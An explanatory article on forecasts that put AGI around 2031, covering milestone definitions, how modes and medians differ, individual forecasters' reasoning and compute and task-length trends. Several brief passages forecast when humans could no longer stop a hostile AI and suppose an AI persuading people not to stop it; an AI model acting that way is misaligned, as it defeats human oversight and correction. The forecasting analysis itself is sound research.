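# Forecasts of AGI around 2031 and a fast takeoff to superintelligence: how they are made and how they compare with expert surveys

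## What an AGI date refers to and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or nearly all of the cognitive work that people do. There is no agreed test for it, and some people argue that present systems already qualify. Researchers, bloggers, AI companies and forecasting platforms still publish dates for its arrival, and in the first half of 2026 several of those dates were near 2031.

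A forecast of "AGI in 2031" means little unless the reader also knows which event the forecaster has in mind, whether it happens in a laboratory or in the wider economy, how likely the forecaster thinks it is by that year, and what the forecaster assumes will not get in the way. In *My AI Opinions*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander put AGI in 2031 in what he called his modal scenario, the one he finds most likely. But he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a footnote excludes any future with an international pause on AI research or a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

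### The milestones

Some forecasters have nearly stopped using the term "AGI". The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, dates a series of narrower milestones and uses "AGI" only as a loose name for all of them together. Surveys of AI researchers have their own two terms, which the research group AI Impacts defined for respondents in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table runs very roughly from easier to harder.

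| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| AGI, as Alexander uses it | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the top human experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work |
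| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than humans |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The idea of a company choosing between its engineers and its AI comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For modelling, the group uses a more measurable definition. An AI is an Automated Coder if, placed in a present-day company and given 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI. Human engineers might still add something at that point.

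A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It has to match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best one. It must pass the Automated Coder test too, so by definition it cannot arrive before the Automated Coder.

An AI system counts as TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not fill them all at once, but it must be able to fill any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best person in a field is 4 standard deviations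 above the median, a superintelligence is 8 above that person, or 12 above the median.

The order of milestones is less certain after the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI might be better at AI research than everyone at an AI company and still be a mediocre litigator. It is unclear how soon general ability would follow research ability, and the modellers call their own conversion from one to the other "very rough". Alexander's AGI is also hard to place, because AI could take over 90% of knowledge-work jobs before or after it surpasses the best AI researchers.

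HLMI covers every task that workers do, which on a plain reading includes plumbing and surgery, while TED-AI and superintelligence cover only cognitive work. Superintelligence could therefore arrive before HLMI if robotics lags. HLMI has also been defined in more than one way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives an older and much less demanding definition, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

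Researchers surveyed in 2023 put FAOL at 2116, 69 years after their date of 2047 for HLMI. This is strange because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues explain FAOL as a milestone that needs economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts asked only whether such machines "could be built".

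Definitions of "superintelligence" also vary. AI Impacts asked respondents about machines vastly better than humans at all professions, and counted being vastly cheaper as one way of being better. Alexander uses two levels. At the lower level, AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though it may be a different AI in each field. He calls the higher level "Bostromian", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI at that level could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories.

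None of these boundaries is sharp. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below and plan for it, but once inside they cannot agree on when they entered.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

An AI company can have a system for months before anyone outside can use it, and the system's effects may take years to appear in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish three events. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

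AI researchers and economists seem to disagree partly because researchers mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Forecasters disagree about how far apart the events will be. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Alexander's "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable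 in most jobs to being present in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster. AGI could also do much of the work of installing itself, such as connecting a firm's systems and training its staff. Regulation could slow adoption, and it accounts for almost all of the chance he gives to a gap of more than ten years.

Alexander's median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that outdoes the top geniuses, and ten years for diffusion. So he thinks AI smarter than any human will probably exist while ordinary firms are still adopting human-level AI.

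Some forecasters choose a target that combines an AI capability with a change in the wider world. Ord dates "transformative AI", loosely AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030, and part of the eight-year gap may come from the difference in targets.

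### Why one forecaster can name three years

Most of these forecasters spread their probability over many years, usually with a long right tail, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take many decades. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a forecaster allows only six possible dates.

| Year AGI arrives | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | 2040 | 2055 | 2095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
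| Chance of that year | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance by the end of that year | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The mode, the single likeliest year, is 2031. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, here 2034. The mean is the average of the years, each weighted by its chance:

0.10 × 2029 + 0.30 × 2031 + 0.20 × 2034 + 0.20 × 2040 + 0.15 × 2055 + 0.05 × 2095 = 2040

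So this forecaster can truthfully answer "2031", "2034" or "2040" without changing their mind. Even if they answer "2031", they see a 60% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

The mean depends heavily on the far tail. Moving the last 5% of the probability from 2095 to 2295 raises the mean to 2050 but doesn't change the mode or the median. If the forecaster gives any chance that AGI never arrives, there is no finite mean. Forecasters therefore tend to quote medians, sometimes with an 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability.

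Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI has the same lopsided shape. In the version Ord discusses, the mode is 2028, but the chance of TED-AI by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years" because almost everyone would take that to mean "between three and five". He thinks people tend to treat a named year as a deadline and start complaining once it has passed.

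Press coverage has already confused the mode of a forecast with its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in what was then their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers that reported the group had pushed its dates back compared that old mode with a newer median or model output, as the group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026). When medians are compared, Kokotajlo's date for AGI did move later, from 2028 in his April 2025 forecast to December 2030 in his January 2026 forecast.

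The same post also distinguishes the date a model produces when every input is set to its median. This date can differ a lot from the median of many simulated runs, in which the inputs vary together.

Forecasters can also use "modal" loosely. Alexander puts 25% of his probability on the year and a half from his post through 2027, and another 25% on the seven years from 2028 to 2034, which averages less than 4% a year. A smooth curve fitted to those figures would peak well before 2031. His 2031 is presumably the date in the story he finds most representative, rather than the statistical mode.

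### Conditions and takeoff

Many AGI dates are conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as government intervention. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. AI Impacts gave respondents to the 2023 survey a vaguer condition, telling them to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". It is unclear whether a negotiated pause would count as such a disruption.

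A condition can move a date by years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 if nothing deliberately slows progress, and separately sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule AGI out until after 2034. The overall chance by 2034 is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%

and the unconditional median falls some time after 2034. Alexander's conditions matter in just this way, because he gives a 40% chance to a well-designed pause agreed between the United States and China. That figure cannot go straight into the sum, though. It covers the whole period until humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and he expects that point to come some years after AGI.

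A forecast's conditions also affect what counts as a miss. If governments halt large training runs in 2028 and 2031 passes without AGI, a forecast that assumed no halt has not failed.

Takeoff is the period between AGI, or a stated milestone near it, and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts about two years or less, though writers use different cutoffs. They also measure takeoff from different milestones. The AI Futures Project often counts from the Automated Coder, Alexander counts from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and AI Impacts asked its respondents to count from HLMI. Any takeoff forecast is conditional on reaching its starting milestone.

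The median date for superintelligence generally differs from the sum of the median AGI date and the median takeoff length. It usually falls later than that sum when the two quantities are independent and have long right tails. But they may not be independent. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early AGI and fast takeoff tend to go together, though Kokotajlo has doubts about that result.

Evidence for particular dates comes from individual forecasters' arguments, trends in computing power and in the length of tasks AI can complete, models of AI doing AI research, forecasting panels, prediction markets, surveys of AI researchers, and the record of earlier predictions.

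## Individual forecasts near 2031 and the reasoning behind them

Alexander gives odds for each step of his forecast and arguments on both sides, so it is the easiest of the 2031 forecasts to analyse. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also forecast 2031, but for a narrower event. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, both had median forecasts near 2031 but later moved them away from that year.

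### Scott Alexander's argument

Alexander thinks AI is in one sense already smart enough for most office work, since it can answer questions about quantum physics. But it still gets confused, makes things up, shows little initiative and has a poor grasp of its situation. He expects these faults to fade fairly soon. His main evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has been growing exponentially, and at the present rate AI would pass human level near the early end of his range. For qualities that are harder to measure, such as awareness of its situation, he relies on his impression that they are improving about as fast.

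METR's tasks are mostly well-specified jobs in software, security and machine learning. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks this kind of work is probably what AI does best. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), he pointed out that AI was still doing badly at messy work such as running a shop. If skill at coding carries over only weakly to messy work, the METR trend could reach human level years before AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

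AGI could come earlier than the trend implies if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. AI companies may soon have far more AI talent than computing power for experiments, and nobody knows how research would go in those conditions. Progress might stall for lack of computing power, or it might "go vertical".

His reasons for later dates are more varied. AI may become harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. It may also need to keep learning on the job, for which keeping notes is no substitute. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028, which would slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms have depended on growing computing power. He puts a quarter of his probability after 2045, mostly to allow for being "fundamentally wrong about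 everything" and partly as a concession to thoughtful people who see AI as a normal technology.

Alexander then forecasts four gaps, all counted from AGI.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI outdoes the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
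| "Bostromian" superintelligence | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop a hostile AI | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The four-year median for above-genius AI is based on the pace of the past few years, in which AI went from worse than a child to expert level in many domains. The gap between expert and genius looks smaller than that. In chess and Go, too, programs that beat everyone came only a few years after the first programs that beat professionals. The comparison may mislead, because AI tends to have very uneven skills. It could win a contest with experts by being far better at some parts and very bad at others, while genius requires a large set of skills that all work.

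The forecast for Bostromian superintelligence has a much longer tail. Inventors usually need many people working with one generation of technology before they can see how to build the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of progress into a year. Alexander replies that the pace of invention has already risen by many orders of magnitude. He thinks people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC. He admits that his odds for the last row are a "hand-wavey" combination of the others. An AI that was extremely good at persuasion might get there sooner by convincing people not to stop it.

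In Alexander's modal scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. Bostromian superintelligence, the strongest kind, appears at about the same time, first in laboratories, and economic output then rises sharply. The gap of some six to eight years between AGI and Bostromian superintelligence is too long for a fast takeoff. He gives a 25% chance that Bostromian superintelligence arrives within two years of AGI, and a 25% to 50% chance that above-genius AI does. AGI in 2031 is therefore his most likely date, but he considers a fast takeoff less likely than a slow one.

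### An example with Alexander's numbers

Alexander does not say how likely above-genius AI is by the end of 2035, but we can estimate it roughly from his figures. His dates for AGI divide the future into four equally likely periods, and his odds for the above-genius gap divide its length into four equally likely ranges. If the two are independent, each of the 16 combinations has a 1/16 chance. The table shows the combinations in which above-genius AI arrives by the end of 2035.

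| AGI arrives | Gap under 1 year | 1 to 4 years | 4 to 10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2027 | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| 2028 to 2034 | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| 2035 to 2045 | Possibly | No | No | No |
| After 2045 or never | No | No | No | No |

In the second row, the cell for a gap of under a year is a certain yes, because above-genius AI would come before the end of 2035 even if AGI arrived on the last day of 2034. With a gap of one to four years, AGI would be early enough in 2029 but not in 2034.

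Three of the 16 cells certainly count and four more might, so the chance is between 3/16 (19%) and 7/16 (44%). Assuming the probability is spread evenly within each cell gives about 30%.

Assuming independence ignores causes that affect both the AGI date and the gap. If AI speeds up its own development, AGI comes earlier and the gap is probably shorter too. Shortages of computing power could delay AGI and lengthen the gap. In the extreme case, the earliest quarter of AGI dates always goes with the shortest quarter of gaps, the second earliest with the second shortest, and so on, so only the diagonal of the table remains. The bounds are then 25% and 50%, and the even-spread estimate rises to a little over 40%. A range of 30% to 40% seems a fair reading of Alexander's numbers, under his condition that no international pause or catastrophe intervenes.

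In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander says that for these numbers he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He favors Lifland because he tends to agree with him in conversation and cannot entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power would not slow algorithmic progress. He also cites a "cowardly" respect for the outside view, meaning that he trusts what usually happens over a detailed argument about this case.

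### How Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TED-AI | about 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
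| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the *AI 2027* scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing it. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028.

Lifland, by contrast, was moving his forecast earlier. He had settled on 2032 in December 2024, after early versions of the group's model gave shorter timelines than he expected and AI did better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. In April 2025, two variants of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder. Lifland chose 2030 for that milestone because he thought the model might be wrong or missing something, then added a year to get 2031 for TED-AI.

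His date then went back to 2033 in July 2025, when the group corrected errors in the model and new evidence suggested that AI tools could slow programmers down. It went to 2035 in November as results came in from a replacement model, which the group published in December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before coding is fully automated.

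By April 2026 both forecasters had reversed direction, and the AI Futures Project gave four reasons:

- METR had published a new version of its measurements, with a faster trend.
- New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on that trend.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the task length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the task length that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

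The last item is a judgement about one model rather than a measurement. With a doubling every four months, cutting the requirement to a third moves the forecast a little over six months earlier, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half.

The August changes were smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other the revenue of AI companies. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He also judged that events so far had moved at about 75% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario, and brought his date forward by one more month.

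The agreement between the methods is perhaps weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed. Part of the August change may also come from the group's new condition that no one deliberately slows AI down.

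Lifland and Kokotajlo have worked from the same model and much the same evidence, but in August their forecasts were still more than two years apart. Lifland has attributed much of the gap between their Automated Coder dates to a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that the progress of coding agents will lead to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. They also disagree about how quickly AI will improve at research taste, which mostly affects what happens after the Automated Coder. When Lifland replaced only Kokotajlo's figure for that rate with his own, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75.

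### Greenblatt and Cotra on automating AI research

Greenblatt's forecasts, which mostly concern the automation of AI research and development, moved later during 2025, as Lifland's did. He had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, in which AI might complete half of METR's eight-hour tasks by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had no very large jumps. Over the year, his median for full automation moved from about January 2032 to about January 2034.

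By April 2026 his forecast was back to early 2031. He explained the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had done better than he expected, and Opus 4.6 then beat his raised expectations. He also expected companies to train models with much more computing power in 2026, and thought better supporting software would get more out of existing models.

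Some of the evidence came from his own experiments. He built a system to coordinate AI agents and gave it two programming projects, each of which would take 3 to 30 person-years. With an hour or two of written guidance from him and occasional reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was poor, but one of the programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects.

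These projects suit AI because results are easy to check. An AI can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat the process for as long as anyone will pay for it. A bad decision usually does little harm. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks of this kind that were about 4 times as long as those it could handle in METR's collection. He now thought the factor was about 20, and that well over 100 was plausible.

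It is less obvious why this should bring the automation of AI research closer, since most AI research is not like that. Experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to decide which ones to run and what the results mean. When Greenblatt set his system to improve a piece of AI research that experts had already heavily optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It mostly made small changes, because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He thinks AI's taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. At the current rate, AI seems to him at least several years away from matching the research taste of top human experts.

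He shortened his forecast anyway. He had not expected AI to be able to do these projects yet, so he concluded that it was more capable in general than he had thought. The length of the checkable tasks that AI could complete also seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, sooner than he had expected. And even engineers with mediocre taste speed up research a good deal if they work fast enough. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

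After going through his numbers more carefully, Greenblatt moved his forecast slightly later. In the published post, early 2031 is his median for AI R&D parity, a weaker milestone than full automation. A company reaches parity when it would be better off firing all the people who work on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020, though those people may still be useful. Under full automation, firing them would slow the work by only about 5%, so the median for that milestone must be somewhat later than early 2031. Greenblatt warned that his views were not very stable and that he had changed them moderately in the previous week.

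Greenblatt's 2031 date therefore refers to a different event from Alexander's. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI is in the second half of 2034, about three and a half years after his median for parity. That is close to Alexander's median for AGI and about a year later than Lifland's April date for TED-AI. Greenblatt expects a much shorter wait between parity and TED-AI, with a median of about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. The figures differ because, when forecasts are skewed, the gap between the two median dates need not equal the median wait.

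The parity test comes from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In spring 2026 her median for parity in AI research was early 2030, about a year before Greenblatt's. Her median for parity in AI production was mid-2032. That milestone also includes the physical work of running and improving AI, such as making chips, building data centres and mining raw materials. Greenblatt's date for a similar milestone was late 2034, though he also required AI to be as good as people at winning wars.

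Cotra's shorter-range forecasts had already turned out too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that number literally, because METR had few tasks of that length and its margin of error ran from about 5 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after the previous record holder, whose estimate was about 5 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In August, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she returned to her other predictions for the year in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and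 she found it harder than she expected to tell whether that prediction had already failed.

A larger surprise came in November, when METR reported that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what that implied for the researchers. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If AI has mainly sped up the algorithms, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

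2² = 4, and 3² = 9

So AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about twelvefold. If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive and stresses that the labour estimate is uncertain, so the one-year figure is better read as a warning than as her new median. But in spring, her median forecast for parity in AI research was still more than three years away.

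### Company heads and Dwarkesh Patel

Anthropic's date is much earlier than any of the 2031 forecasts. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, a higher bar than the one Alexander sets for AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI company with an official date, and argues for scepticism about that date.

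Heads of AI companies see models before anyone else does, but they also have investors to persuade, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their forecasts. Their recent record is better than many people assume. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored several groups of forecasters on the 18 months to October 2026. He found that nearly all of them had expected slower progress than occurred, and that company leaders, who were mostly the exception, were only a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

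Anthropic was forecasting about two years ahead. If its forecast is off by the same proportion, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. However, Todd's rule fits near-term predictions and may not apply to a milestone this difficult.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a little weight to researchers at AI companies who say that automated AI research is close. Many other researchers disagree, but if nobody inside the companies thought AI could replace their programmers by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could.

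Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, was for some time a well-known sceptic of short timelines. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. That autumn his interviews dominated discussion in the industry. According to Wiblin, they left the impression that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually as people do, or changed in some other basic way.

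On 13 November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, and he expects the same to happen in AI research.

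It is unclear how far that comparison holds. The value of a research direction is often harder to check than a proof, and the same difference limited Greenblatt's agents. In July Wiblin had concluded that an AI system's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry was little evidence about AGI. He expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics in any case, and was slightly surprised that it had not done more there already. Progress sped up a great deal over the next four months, so Patel had more evidence than Wiblin did.

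Over the first half of 2026, Wiblin moved his own forecast about a year earlier, a shift he thought was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. Useful coding agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed. AI companies' revenue had grown very rapidly, and Anthropic was reporting that AI significantly sped up its own research. He had also worried that AI was improving only because more money was being spent on each answer, until an analysis of METR's tasks found that AI consistently cost about 3% as much as a person. He still saw a very real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

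Many forecasts moved again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nothing substantially slows development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of that at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agrees that forecasts should be shorter but thinks many people were catching up with news they could have acted on months before. Others still disagree, including the researcher Ege Erdil, who gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate on Patel's podcast later that month.

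### From an anchor to a date

All of these forecasters start by extrapolating. Alexander extrapolates METR's trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a weighted mixture of their three methods. Greenblatt and Patel reason less formally, from what AI has recently done in one domain to what they expect it to do soon in others.

They then adjust for whatever the anchor leaves out. In August Lifland moved his Automated Coder date later because the model does not include training data as a separate obstacle. He made the subsequent takeoff faster because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacturing. His co-author Brendan Halstead, concerned about the same omission, capped the length of takeoff in most simulated runs. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case real research has steps that cannot be sped up.

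Forecasters also adjust for model errors they cannot identify. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident, so he reduced them to 60% and 80%. Lifland made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, moving its date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he thinks this was right.

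Such allowances usually lengthen the right tail of a forecast and move its median later. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder has a median of January 2030, with a 10% chance that it comes before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. In November, however, the surprise was a larger speed-up than expected. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of one as large as METR's report implied.

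The last step is to give some weight to what other forecasters think. Alexander does this openly with Lifland's views. The AI Futures Project's August post gives a more precise example. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, measured as the amount above normal speed, appeared to be doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both thought the true doubling time was longer. In the group's simplest model, this change delays the Automated Coder from about November 2027 to May 2028.

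## Extrapolating trends in compute and task length

AI developers use more computing power and more efficient algorithms every year, and their models complete longer and longer tasks. People who expect AGI within a few years mostly assume that these trends will continue until it arrives. Task length gets the most attention because forecasters can turn its trend into a date for AGI with simple arithmetic.

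### Computing power and algorithms

The amount of computation in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Better algorithms reach the same level of ability with less computation, so forecasters multiply the growth in computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get the growth in effective compute. To take round numbers, if the largest training runs use four times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

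Hardware is easier to track, because companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can train anything. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing capacity they add has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. These figures don't measure growth in the compute used for a single training run, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

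Forecasters have to infer progress in algorithms from how much less it costs to get the same result. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* for October that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than they did for any earlier transformative technology. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower margins, so they are only a rough guide to progress in algorithms.

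Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from hardware economics and from investors risking their own money. But nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take, so forecasters tend to extrapolate what AI can do instead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is not much use for extrapolating trends, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models get nearly everything right, and scores stop rising. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

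Epoch AI has also built a separate index for mathematics, which shows how such a scale can work. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the recorded answers. Two models can be compared on the same scale without having taken the same tests, as long as there are enough results from other models to link those tests. To match the main index, Epoch AI scaled the mathematics index so that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

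In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the main index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The previous leaders were GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. A single score can hide differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra was ahead in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

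The index is useful for seeing whether progress has sped up, but less so for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because no score corresponds to AGI and a point has no meaning outside the scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale is in hours of human work, which is much easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

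1. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a collection of tasks, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Where it has no successful attempt to go on, it estimates the length.
2. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.

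The standard curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log2 t − log2 h)))

where t is the length of the task for a human, β is how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%. If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 15 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

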